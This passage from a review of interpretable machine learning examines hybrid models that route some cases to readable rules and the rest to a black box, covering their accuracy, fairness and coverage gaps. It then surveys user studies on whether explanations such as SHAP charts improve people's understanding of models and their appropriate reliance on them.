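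accuracy of the routed model = C × (accuracy of h_s inside Ω) + (1 − C) × (accuracy of h_c outside Ω)

Suppose a lender applies a few rules to 60% of applicants, and the rules are right 88% of the time. A black-box model handles the other 40% and is right 80% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 80% = 84.8%.

The rules score higher than the black box only because they handle easier cases. The black box would have been right on 89% of those cases, compared with 88% for the rules. Using the black box for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.6 × 89 + 0.4 × 80 = 85.4%. For every 10,000 applicants, routing therefore causes 60 more mistakes and gives 6,000 people a decision they can read. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

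The routed model can be more accurate than the black box alone in two ways. The rules might beat the black box inside Ω, perhaps because the black box has fitted noise there. If the rules handle 60% of cases, each point of accuracy they gain over the black box on those cases adds 0.6 points overall. Alternatively, the developer might retrain the black box with a focus on the cases outside Ω. In the lender's example, the retrained black box would have to improve by more than 1.5 points on those cases, to above 81.5%, to outweigh the one point the rules lose inside Ω.

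### How developers find the region

Tong Wang and Qihang Lin developed an early family of routed models in *Hybrid Predictive Model*. They start with a trained black box and look for cases that a simpler model could handle. In one design, one set of rules predicts yes for some cases, another set predicts no for others, and the black box predicts the rest. In another, the simpler model is a linear formula with two cut-offs. A lender could approve everyone who scores at least 60 on its formula, refuse everyone below 40, and send the rest to a random forest. The applicant who scored 46 in the opening example would go to the forest, which gave her 41, and the lender would refuse her.

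For the rule-based designs, Ferry and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules + β × share of cases left to the black box

The developer chooses λ and β. If β is 0.01, for example, moving half of all cases from the black box to the rules justifies losing up to half a percentage point of accuracy, ignoring the penalty for extra rules.

This gives the developer only loose control over the transparency share, partly because the algorithm that builds Wang and Lin's rule sets changes the rules at random and keeps the changes that help. On census data, Ferry and colleagues found that the share jumped from 0 to about 50% when β reached roughly 0.01. Repeated runs with the same settings also gave very different shares.

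The companion rule list, which Wang developed with Danqing Pan and Satoshi Hara in 2020, lets the developer choose from several shares of cases for the rules to handle. A list of three rules gives three routed models, because the black box can take over after any of the rules. But the available shares vary from run to run. On the Florida criminal records, a developer who wanted the rules to handle at least 50% of cases would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs.

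Ferry and colleagues solved this problem with HybridCORELS, which adapts the CORELS algorithm for finding optimal rule lists. The developer sets the minimum share of training cases that the rule list must cover, and the algorithm rejects any list that covers fewer. If the search finishes, the resulting list is guaranteed to score best on the algorithm's objective among those built from the candidate rules, but only on the training data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits Ferry and colleagues with a unified treatment of the field, first circulated in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024.

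### Why there might be a best share

Ferry and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect some intermediate share to work best. They illustrate it with a large square divided into 36 small ones. A complex model can give each small square either of two colours, which allows 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. If the 16 squares in the middle form four blocks, each of a single colour, a simple model can colour them with only four choices, leaving 20 for the complex model. Together they allow 2²⁴ patterns, or about 17 million. With fewer patterns to choose from, a learning algorithm is less likely to find a wrong one that happens to fit the training data.

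Their theorem limits the chance that a routed model fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new cases. Let M be the number of training cases, |H_s| and |H_c| the numbers of simple and complex models available, and ε an error rate. If the region is known in advance, the chance that the model's true error rate exceeds ε is at most:

(1 − |H_c|)Cᴹ + (1 − |H_s|)(1 − C)ᴹ + |H_c|((1 − C)e^(−ε) + C)ᴹ + |H_s|(Ce^(−ε) + 1 − C)ᴹ

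The last two terms usually matter most. The third grows as C rises, because fewer training cases remain to rule out bad complex models. The fourth grows as C falls, because fewer cases remain to rule out bad simple ones. (The first two terms correct for the unlikely event that one of the models gets no training cases at all.) For example, take 600 training cases, 1,000 simple models, a billion complex models and an error rate of 10%:

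| Transparency share | Limit on the chance that the error rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 40% | less than 0.0001% |
| 60% | 8% |

The limit is much lower at 40% than at either of the other shares. Ferry and colleagues call the share with the lowest limit a "sweet spot". This share rises with more training cases and falls when there are more complex models to choose from, because the black box then needs more of the data.

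The theorem assumes that some available routed model makes no errors, which is unrealistic for predicting something like reoffending. Ferry and colleagues also warn that the bound is loose and that the share optimizing it won't match the best share in practice, which developers have to find by experiment.

The bound can help a developer compare shares, but it doesn't show that routing is better than using the black box alone. The standard bound for choosing one model from H_c, assuming that one of them is perfect, is |H_c|e^(−εM). In the example above this is about 10⁻¹⁷, far below the routed model's bound at any share. Whenever the standard bound is below 1, and so informative, the routed model's bound is at least as high. The routed model's bound is also at least 1 when C is 0 or 1, because one component then has no data, so a low point in between is partly a result of how the bound is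 built. The coloured squares support routing better than the theorem does, because the theorem counts all 2³⁶ ways of colouring the whole square even though the complex model has to colour only part of it.

### Training the black box first or last

Wang and Lin train the black box first, so a developer who already has a good one can add rules to it. She can use its predictions to choose rules that correct its mistakes. HybridCORELS can also train the black box first.

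Ferry and colleagues also proposed training the rules first. The rules take the easiest cases, and the black box then concentrates on the others. The black box still trains on all the data, so that it doesn't overfit a small remainder, but mistakes on the cases left to it count for more. In their main comparison, they weighted these mistakes 2.7 times as heavily as the rest. However, the black box can't correct the rules' errors, because the rules have already fixed which cases each model gets.

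This extra weighting improved accuracy outside Ω in 93% of experiments with one type of black box and the best setting. The largest improvement was 2.27 percentage points, but the black box handled only about 5% of cases in that experiment, so overall accuracy rose by only about 0.11 points.

Ferry and colleagues tested HybridCORELS on predicting reoffending from 6,150 Florida criminal records, high income from 48,842 US census records, and employment from 203,358 Texas survey records. They used three types of black box and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. On the income and employment data, routed models could use rules for about 70% of people and remain as accurate as the black box alone, whichever type of black box they used. This is the best evidence that routing can increase transparency without reducing accuracy.

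These are examples from one division of the employment data, all with the same type of black box:

| Method | Trained first | Accuracy | Transparency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | Black box | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Companion rule list | Black box | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| HybridCORELS | Black box | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| HybridCORELS | Rules | 74.0% | 70.1% |

The figures are slightly too high, because Ferry and colleagues used the test data to pick each method's most accurate version with a share between 60% and 80%. But the three best methods are close enough in accuracy that a developer could choose between them for other reasons, such as how much control each gives over the share.

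Only the Florida data showed a consistent gain in accuracy. With the rules trained first, Ferry and colleagues' routed models were most accurate when rules handled an intermediate share of defendants, and at that share they beat the black box alone. One such model used three rules for 42.7% of defendants and a random forest for the rest, and was right 68.1% of the time. Each test set had only about 1,230 defendants, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A small gain on one split of the data would mean little, but the pattern held on average across the five splits. The Florida dataset is also the smallest of the three, which fits the idea that rules help by keeping the black box from overfitting.

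On these Florida records, however, Rudin's short rule list alone was about as accurate as the COMPAS score. A court that wants readable decisions should therefore compare a routed model with a fully readable one as well as with the forest. Ferry and colleagues compared rule-based hybrids and black boxes, but no additive models. If a boosting machine came within 0.002 AUC of a black box on the income data, as it did on average across the 24 real-world datasets, a developer could have a transparency share of 100% with almost no loss of accuracy. Routing would then mainly help people who can use a short rule but not a set of curves.

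### Who gets the black box

The transparency share counts every case equally, but the cases left to the black box may be the ones in which people most need an explanation. A developer who trains the rules first deliberately gives them the easy cases. A formula with two cut-offs similarly decides the clear cases and leaves the borderline ones to the black box.

In the lender's example, out of every 100 applicants, the rules handle 60 and make 7.2 mistakes, while the black box handles 40 and makes 8. More than half of the mistakes therefore affect people who can't read how the lender reached its decision.

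The division can be uneven. For example, none of the three rules for Florida defendants covers anyone under 24, so the random forest always handles those defendants, whatever their records.

In 2026, Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured how transparency, the share of people who get a readable decision, differed between groups for the hybrid rule set, the companion rule list and both versions of HybridCORELS. They retrained each method on 1,000 resampled versions of the data at each of ten settings and kept the models with nearly the best accuracy. In some cases, the gap between two groups was close to 100 percentage points, so almost everyone in one group got a readable decision and almost nobody in the other did. With hybrid rule sets trained on the Florida data, African-American defendants were generally less likely to get a readable decision than other groups.

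The division between the rules and the black box can also be arbitrary for individuals. When the rules handled an intermediate share of cases, similarly accurate models often differed in which one they sent a particular person to. A person may therefore get no readable reason for the decision about her simply because the developer happened to train one version of the model rather than another.

To reduce the gap in coverage between groups, Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed HybridCORELS to reject any rule list whose coverage differed by more than five percentage points between groups in the training data. On the Florida data, this also greatly reduced the gap for new defendants, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. The change often made the predictions fairer too, but it didn't make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary, because two lists can cover equal shares of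 every group and still cover different people.

People whom the gate sends to the black box still need a post-hoc explanation, and it has the problems that Rudin describes. Routing adds another problem, because the developer has to explain the whole system and not just its black box. For example, the rules don't cover a 28-year-old defendant with no prior crimes, and the forest might predict that he will reoffend. If he were 30, the first rule would apply and the system would predict that he won't. A counterfactual computed from the forest alone could miss this, because the forest might give the same prediction for a 30-year-old. SHAP and LIME have the same problem when applied to the forest alone, since both rely on predictions for altered versions of a case, and some of those versions would go to the rules.

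Ferry and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which a committee of experts checks the black box's decisions. Routing would help here because a higher transparency share leaves the committee fewer decisions to check, although each may take longer if most are difficult cases.

*Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (2026) replaces the black box with simple models, such as constants or straight lines, each fitted to one region of the inputs. In one example, seven of these models together perform reasonably well. To understand a prediction, a reader has to understand both how the inputs are divided and the model for the relevant region. The method also has no black box to fall back on where simple models do badly.

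### Images and language

Ferry et al. and Jabbar Zare et al. tested routed models only on tabular data. Their gates depend on columns a reader can understand, such as age or number of prior crimes. An image is made of pixels, and no rule about a few pixels would tell a doctor why a scan went to one model and not the other. A developer could train a neural network to detect meaningful features, such as a shadow on a lung, and write rules about those. But the network would be another black box, and a patient could understand the rule without knowing why the network detected a shadow.

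A black box can improve accuracy more here than it can on tables, and Rudin grants that neural networks dominate image and language tasks. Simple models may therefore handle only a small share of the inputs without losing accuracy. A routed model could still be useful, for instance if a rule rejected blurred scans before a network examined the others, but most patients would get an opaque prediction.

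*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) evaluates a different kind of hybrid, which builds symbolic knowledge into a neural network, and argues that such models could replace black boxes in various domains. These models use a single predictor for every case, so their accuracy doesn't show whether routing would work for images or text. The finding that rules can take over 70% of cases without loss of accuracy therefore rests on two tabular datasets, both from US population surveys.

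## Whether people understand the combination better

Adding a SHAP chart to a readable model can't make its predictions more accurate, but it might help people understand them. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared a readable model, a black box, and a black box with SHAP charts. It didn't include a readable model with SHAP charts, so it couldn't test the combination.

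### Three cells out of four

Bell and colleagues ran two online studies with 168 people each. In the first, people who worked in schools used models that predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. In the second, people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, to help the county decide which houses its tax assessors should inspect.

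Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, shown with or without SHAP charts. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off.

Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model as a whole, so even the forest without SHAP came with a global explanation. The tree and the formula came with the same kind of information, making them a weak version of the combination. But because every group had it, the studies can't show whether it helped.

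For each system, participants first saw the details of one pupil or house and predicted the model's output. They then saw another case with its output and chose which of five features was most important to the model overall. Afterwards they rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

On average, people predicted the outputs of black boxes and interpretable models about equally well. Bell and colleagues tested the difference by looking at people who got one of their two systems right and the other wrong. In both studies the p-value was 0.296, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if there were no real difference. Given the test they used, that corresponds to 20 people who succeeded only with the black box and 13 only with the interpretable model, out of the 160 whose answers they analysed.

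The gap is 7 people, or about 4 percentage points. Samples of this size are too small to show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to predict. Each study's result is compatible with anything from an advantage of about 3 points for interpretable models to one of about 11 points for black boxes, so a large advantage for interpretable models is unlikely.

The four systems differed more than these averages suggest. With houses, people predicted best using the forest with SHAP, and they did significantly worse with either the forest without SHAP or the formula than with the tree. With pupils, people predicted best using the forest without SHAP, though no system differed significantly from the tree. SHAP therefore seems to have helped in one study and not in the other. These results support a narrower claim than Bell and colleagues' statement that black boxes, with and without SHAP, led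 to the best performance in both studies.

### What people found confusing

The education study shows that people's performance on a task can be very different from how they feel about a system. The last column gives the share of people whose average confusion rating was at least 4 out of 5.

| System | People | Named the most important feature | Found the system confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 69 | 87% | 20% |
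| Forest with SHAP | 91 | 96% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 83 | 78% | 27% |
| Linear formula | 77 | 94% | 53% |

More than half of the people who saw the formula found it confusing, but nearly all of them could use it to name the most important feature. The tree diagram confused people less, but they made more mistakes with it. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to choose a feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though they had just read which features mattered most. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people with the formula chose the house's grade. The 76 people with the tree split mainly between the living area (30), the size above ground (24) and the grade (20), so at most 39% of them could have been right.

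Bell and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this task. It showed people one pupil or house and then asked about the model as a whole, and some answered about that single case instead. The wording also favoured SHAP, because the top feature in the chart each person saw was almost always the most important one overall. If the two had differed more often, the chart might have led people to the wrong answer.

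In both studies, people rated interpretable models as more confusing than black boxes (p = 0.004 in the pupil study and p < 0.001 in the housing study). In the housing study, they also felt they understood the interpretable models less well. The two kinds of model did not differ on the two tasks, but Bell and colleagues incorrectly write in their discussion that they did not differ on any of the four measures.

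They suggest that people can understand what a system does without understanding how it works, just as most people can use a television without knowing how it produces a picture. This is a fair reading of the first task, in which people only had to predict an output. Such understanding wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses a pupil's sex.

### Which black box was more accurate

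Bell and colleagues also suggest that black boxes may often be both the most accurate models and the easiest to understand. They trained seven kinds of model and used two main measures of accuracy. The first was the share of all predictions that were right. The second was precision among the top quarter, the share that were right among the 25% of cases the model scored highest, which suits a school that can tutor only a quarter of its pupils.

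| Model | Pupils: all predictions | Pupils: top quarter | Houses: all predictions | Houses: top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (black box) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box and the best interpretable model scored within about a point of each other on all predictions, and scored the same on the top quarter of pupils. The one large gap was on the top quarter of houses, where XGBoost reached 85% and the decision tree 78%. But the participants used the random forest instead of XGBoost, and it had the same precision as the decision tree on houses and as the linear regression on pupils. The evidence that a black box is more accurate therefore comes from a different model than the evidence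 that people understand it.

### A mistake in the survey

Rong and colleagues appear to describe this experiment as if it had tested the combination. They write that people predicted the outputs of black boxes without explanations better than those of "white-box models with SHAP values", but no group saw a white-box model with SHAP. Their summary table correctly reports that SHAP had a negative effect for the black box in the education study. A reader who believed the sentence in the text would think researchers had already tested adding SHAP to a readable model and found that it did harm.

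### A breakdown of an admissions decision

In other experiments, seeing how a readable model worked did improve understanding. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 people in the US to work out how an algorithm decided which applicants to admit to a master's programme. The algorithm, a linear model with 15 features, sorted applicants into four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

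All participants worked with this same model. Some saw a bar chart that broke down an applicant's score, showing how much each feature contributed and where the cut-offs lay. Cheng and colleagues call this the white-box explanation. Others saw only the applicant's details and the decision. Within each of these two groups, some people could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others could only browse fixed examples. A control group saw only a list of the features.

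Participants then answered 12 questions, in which they either predicted a decision or chose which of several changes would help an applicant most. In three questions, the researchers had hidden the names of the features, so participants couldn't rely on common sense. People can guess that better grades help an applicant, so a right answer about grades doesn't show that they understand the model.

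The control group answered 4.6 questions correctly. These are the averages for the other groups, calculated from the differences that Cheng and colleagues report:

| | Fixed examples | Could change the details |
|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Breakdown | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The breakdown raised scores by 0.8 of a question when the examples were fixed and by 0.6 when people could change the details. Cheng and colleagues report a larger gain, 1.09, but their coefficients are consistent with each other only if the comparison group for the breakdown included the control group. With about 40 people in each group, either of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but together they make a modest benefit fairly likely. The breakdown barely changed how well people thought they understood the algorithm, adding less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale.

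Letting people change the details helped more, by at least about one and a half questions, and made them feel they understood the algorithm better. But they also spent several minutes longer on the task than people who couldn't change the details.

This experiment comes closer than Bell's to testing the combination. For a linear model, a breakdown of one applicant's score contains nearly the same information as a SHAP chart, and changing the applicant's details to see how the result changes is a way of finding counterfactuals by hand. People who had both did better than people who had either one, but only slightly better than people who could only change the details. Nobody saw the model's formula, so the results suggest that a local breakdown helps people who can't see the model, but the experiment didn't test whether it helps people who can.

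### What people believed they had learned

In John-Mathews's loan experiment, only the interpretable model's points improved scores on all three kinds of question. Before the tests, John-Mathews also asked people to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| Rating | No explanation | Points | Shapley | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand the algorithm | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
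| I could change my request to get the loan | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| I could predict the result of another request | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |

People with the counterfactual felt better able to predict other results than people with no explanation, but their predictions were less accurate. People with the points also felt more confident than those with no explanation, and they did predict more accurately.

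If a bank gave applicants both the points and a counterfactual, the counterfactual might distract them from using the points to answer other questions. Or applicants might use each for the questions it suits. John-Mathews's data fit both possibilities, because no participant saw the two together.

These ratings are the reverse of those in Bell's studies, where people found interpretable models more confusing. Presentation may explain some of the difference. The French participants saw a table of points for six features, while the American teachers saw a regression formula or a tree diagram fitted to data with 33 features. All of these are interpretable models, but a person can use a short table of points without knowing what a coefficient is.

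Another experiment, in *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), compared an interactive diagram of a readable causal model with SHAP, again as alternatives. Its designers chose SHAP because it approximates a model's predictions without showing the model.

### Adding a local explanation to a global one

Some researchers have given people global and local explanations together. A global explanation shows some of how a whole system works, as an interpretable model does, so these experiments give some idea of what a local explanation might add to such a model. However, the experiments used systems that recommend research papers, films or news, where there is often no correct output, while most of the other evidence comes from predictions on tabular data.

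Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, studied a system that recommends computer-science papers using a linear model with a weight for each of 15,000 words and phrases. The global explanation used the model's weights to list the 80 terms most closely related to a person's feed, and people could search for the others. The local explanation gave two to four terms that helped explain why the system recommended a particular paper. This is close to an interpretable model combined with post-hoc explanations, although a person who can look up any one weight still can't follow all 15,000.

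In an exploratory study, 15 researchers used the system with the global and local explanations one at a time, in random order, and another 15 used it with both at once. Those who had both were more likely to agree that they could explain how they wanted the system to improve than those who had only the global explanation (p = 0.015) or only the local one (p = 0.030).

These results are weak. They rely on self-reports, and Radensky and colleagues made roughly 25 comparisons between the groups across about nine ratings. One or two of those would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. None of the differences remained significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

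The team then ran a controlled study with another 30 researchers to check the result. Participants judged whether six recommended papers were relevant to a topic, then guessed how the system would rank three others. They also rated whether they could explain how to improve the system. None of the planned comparisons was significant, including the one that had looked promising. Rong and colleagues write in their survey that this work provides evidence that both explanations together are better than either alone. This is true of the first study, but it leaves out the second.

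Radensky and colleagues did find a difference in speed. On one of the two topics, misinformation on social media, people with both explanations took longer to pick out irrelevant papers than people with either one alone. They also took longer than people with only the global explanation to work out which relevant paper the system would rank too low. This is plausible, since people with two explanations have more to read, but the evidence is weak because the team hadn't planned the analysis, it involved only 22 people, and the other topic didn't show this pattern.

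In the exploratory study, 9 of the 30 participants mentioned forgetting the local explanations or rarely using them, while only one mentioned not using the global explanation. The layout may be partly responsible, because people had to click a button under each paper to see why the system had chosen it. Someone who already has a description of the whole system may not look for an explanation of one case.

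### An eye-tracking experiment

A larger experiment gives a more favourable result. *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of 277 people using a recommender system. Some saw a local explanation, some a global one, some a joint one that combined the two, and a control group saw none. Each explanation was either text alone or text with illustrations.

The published abstract reports only that joint explanations did better than no explanation, which doesn't show whether the combination beats either kind alone. The closing chapter of Wang's (2026) University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Is explanation the cure?*, covers what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that joint explanations produced better objective and perceived understanding than either local or global explanations alone, and that neither single kind did better than the other. The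 chapter doesn't give the size of these differences.

People looked at joint explanations for longer, and those who looked for longer understood more. Wang concludes that attention is part of why joint explanations work. But joint explanations also contain more information. If some questions concerned the system in general and others a particular recommendation, only people with the joint explanation had read something relevant to both. Adding a group that saw two local explanations, or two global ones, would help separate the effect of combining the two kinds from the effect of giving more information.

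The explanations were also very short. In Wang's example, the text says that the system compared a film's features with the person's profile, and that this science-fiction film was a 75% fit. A sentence about how a system works tells a person much less than a model they can read from input to output. The experiment therefore supports adding a local explanation to a brief global one, but provides less evidence about adding a chart to a formula or a tree.

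Counterfactuals may also help when added to other explanations. Jalali and Haslhofer (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP explanations of a black-box model. They found that counterfactuals and examples of the model's errors could significantly improve people's understanding of how the model made decisions.

### Matching the explanation to the task

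These experiments disagree partly because they gave people different tasks. A linear formula shows the weights, which helps people name the most important feature. But to predict an output, they have to multiply each of a pupil's details by its weight, add up the results and compare the total with the cut-off. People who had the formula in Bell's studies did relatively badly at this, especially with houses. Bell and colleagues think this is because the formula shows how the model works in general, while the task was about a single case.

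The bar chart in the admissions experiment did that arithmetic for people. It showed each weighted feature, the total and the cut-offs, and people who saw it answered somewhat more questions correctly. The two experiments used different models, questions and participants, so they can only be compared loosely. Still, the comparison suggests that a local explanation of a readable model is most likely to be useful when it does sums that people could do themselves but, with 15 features, rarely would.

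For other tasks, a chart about one case may not help, or may distract. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she asked for a larger loan needs the weights, and the Shapley charts in John-Mathews's experiment didn't supply them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, the survey by Rong and colleagues, describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which the benefit of explanations also depended on the task. A readable logistic regression helped people alter inputs to change a model's output, but none of the explanations significantly helped people predict outputs.

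The choice of case also matters. Jalali and Haslhofer found that people understood SHAP explanations significantly less well when a case lay close to the model's decision boundary. The applicant who scored 46 when she needed 50 is such a case. People who fall just short of a cut-off have the most to gain from knowing what counted against them, but their explanations may be the hardest to follow.

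### Too much to read

Information overload could explain why a second explanation sometimes fails to help. People may be able to take in only so much about a model at once, so adding more would interfere with what they would otherwise have understood.

Bell and colleagues compared people who found a system confusing with people who didn't. In the education study, the confused people were substantially worse at predicting outputs, except for those who had the forest without SHAP, who did well even when they said it confused them. People who weren't confused did best, which suggests that extra information helps those who can absorb it.

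This pattern fits overload but doesn't establish it. People rated their confusion after the tasks, so some may have called a system confusing because they had struggled with it. Some groups were also small. Only 14 people found the forest without SHAP confusing, and only 14 gave the formula a low confusion rating. A better test would randomly assign people different amounts of information with the same model and measure whether their scores rose and then fell as the amount increased.

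Cheng and colleagues offer another reason why people might feel confused by a readable model. A breakdown with 15 coloured bars shows how complicated the decision is, so people may correctly realise how much there is to know, but then rate their understanding lower than they should. People may feel they have understood a black box because they see less of its complexity. The survey by Rong and colleagues cites evidence of this from Chromik and colleagues, who found that people consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it.

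These findings lead to opposite predictions about the missing combination, the linear formula with SHAP charts. In the education study, 20% of the people who had the forest alone found it confusing, compared with 38% of those who also had SHAP charts. The formula alone already confused 53%, so if SHAP charts added confusion there too, the combination might well be worse. But the formula seems to have confused people partly because it left them to do the arithmetic. A chart that did it for them might make the combination easier to use than the formula alone, despite adding more to the page. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people can ignore the part they don't need.

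Designers can let people choose how much explanation to see. The researchers who tried out early designs of the paper recommender mostly wanted to open and close the explanations themselves. Wang similarly recommends layered explanations, which start short and offer more detail to those who want it. In Wang's experiment, adding illustrations to the text slightly increased the time people spent looking but did not improve their understanding.

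### Who is reading

The participants in these experiments ranged from a cross-section of French adults to computer-science researchers, and it is unclear how much this affected the results. Wang tested joint explanations again in a news recommender, this time comparing them with no explanation. People who knew more about AI, had more skill with it and viewed it more favourably understood the system better with the explanation. The understanding of people with less competence generally did not improve comparably.

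Cheng and colleagues found no such difference. People with a degree answered about one more question correctly, but the breakdown helped people with and without degrees about equally. People who knew more about technology rated their own understanding higher but did not score higher. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect of education, and having a degree isn't the same as being competent with AI. The explanations also differed, since Cheng's participants could look at a chart while they worked, whereas Wang's had to make sense of a general statement about algorithms.

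Experts and novices may also want different parts of the combination. Radensky and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hohman and colleagues in which data scientists found both local and global explanations useful, but novices preferred local ones and experts preferred global ones. If the same holds for readable models, a bank might give the formula to its analysts and the chart to its customers, and few people would need to use the two together.

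Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use an explanation well, so an analyst who can read a model's formula may still misread the chart beside it. Rong and colleagues report an experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved novices' performance and worsened experts'. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes research in which data scientists tended to misuse explanations from tools such as SHAP and rely on them too much.

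## Whether the combination leads people to trust the right predictions

A loan officer who can predict a model's output may still follow the model when it is wrong, so researchers have to measure reliance separately from understanding. Even two teams of officers who follow a model equally often can differ in how well they rely on it. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and each team follows it 80 times (the numbers are invented):

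| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| Team B | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 |

Both teams show the same amount of trust, but only Team B overrides most of the model's mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions:

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of its right predictions that people follow, and b is the share of its wrong predictions that they follow.

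Team A follows right and wrong predictions at the same rate, as if its officers chose at random when to override. If an explanation led them to follow the model 90% of the time, still at random, they would make 74 correct decisions instead of 68, but they would catch only two of the model's mistakes instead of four. More trust can help when the model is better than the people who use it, but it can't give them more correct decisions than the model's 80. To beat the model, a team has to override more wrong predictions than right ones.

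### Readable models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether being able to read a model helps people rely on it appropriately. Their four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, didn't include post-hoc explanations, so the results apply only to the readable model in a hybrid workflow.

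In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to estimate New York apartment prices either without a model or with a linear model that used two or eight features and had its coefficients visible or hidden. The two-feature model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment.

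For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions significantly better than the others. Those who could see all eight did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no coefficients.

People understood the visible two-feature model better than the hidden eight-feature one, but their final estimates were about as far from the predictions of each (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by copying the model's predicted price than by adjusting it.

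The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten to match typical US homes, gave the same result.

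Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who saw the coefficients may have been overloaded with information and missed the odd layout. They may also have anchored on their own guesses of what the model would predict. Someone who understood the model would correctly guess that it would predict a very high price, and that guess stayed on the screen while she made her own estimate. People who couldn't see the coefficients often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were too low, and the number on their screen was a more sensible price.

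In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one. This time, visible coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the two unusual prices. Giving their own estimates first may have made people look at the apartments more carefully, but the experiment also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, such as not asking people to guess the model's output.

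The fourth experiment comes closest to testing a combination. Its 800 participants saw the two-feature model with either visible or hidden coefficients, and half of each group also saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients again corrected the model less. The warning made people depart further from the model's inflated prices, and among those who saw it, the visible and hidden groups did not differ significantly.

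This study has the two-by-two design needed for a fair test of an explained interpretable model, but the added message described the apartment rather than the model's reasoning. The message helped people using the readable model, but they did no better than people who saw it with the opaque model. The researchers also knew which apartments the model would misprice. In practice, a developer would need a second program to detect unusual cases, and that program would miss errors on cases that look ordinary.

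The researchers themselves used the same coefficients to design the three-bathroom apartment, after noticing how much the model's predicted price rose with each bathroom. A developer who searches a readable model for mistakes can therefore find some that a user overlooks when working case by case.

### What makes people trust a model

Many studies measure trust without checking whether the model deserved it. In a survey of user studies, Rong and colleagues looked at papers that compared explanations with no explanations or with placebos, such as randomly generated explanations. About half found that explanations increased trust. The survey's text lists eight papers that found an increase and six that didn't, while its summary table lists nine of each, with one paper counted in both groups.

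These results don't show whether explanations improve reliance, because a rise in trust could mean that people followed more of the model's mistakes. The survey mentions one experiment, by Wang and Yin, that measured appropriate trust. It found slight evidence that feature-based explanations helped and no clear evidence that counterfactuals did. The survey also describes an experiment in which explanations of less complex models were better at persuading people to make correct decisions. That favours explaining a simpler model over a complex one, but it doesn't show that the simpler model needed an explanation.

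A model's accuracy can matter more to people than its explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), people labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's help. The classifiers labelled 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly. Some participants saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier, some saw four random words, and others saw no highlighting. The analysis covered 286 people.

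The table shows how often people switched to the classifier's label when they had the chance, and their average score on a trust questionnaire.

| Classifier | Highlighted words | Switched to a right label | Switched to a wrong label | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | None | 26% | 6% | 3.0 |
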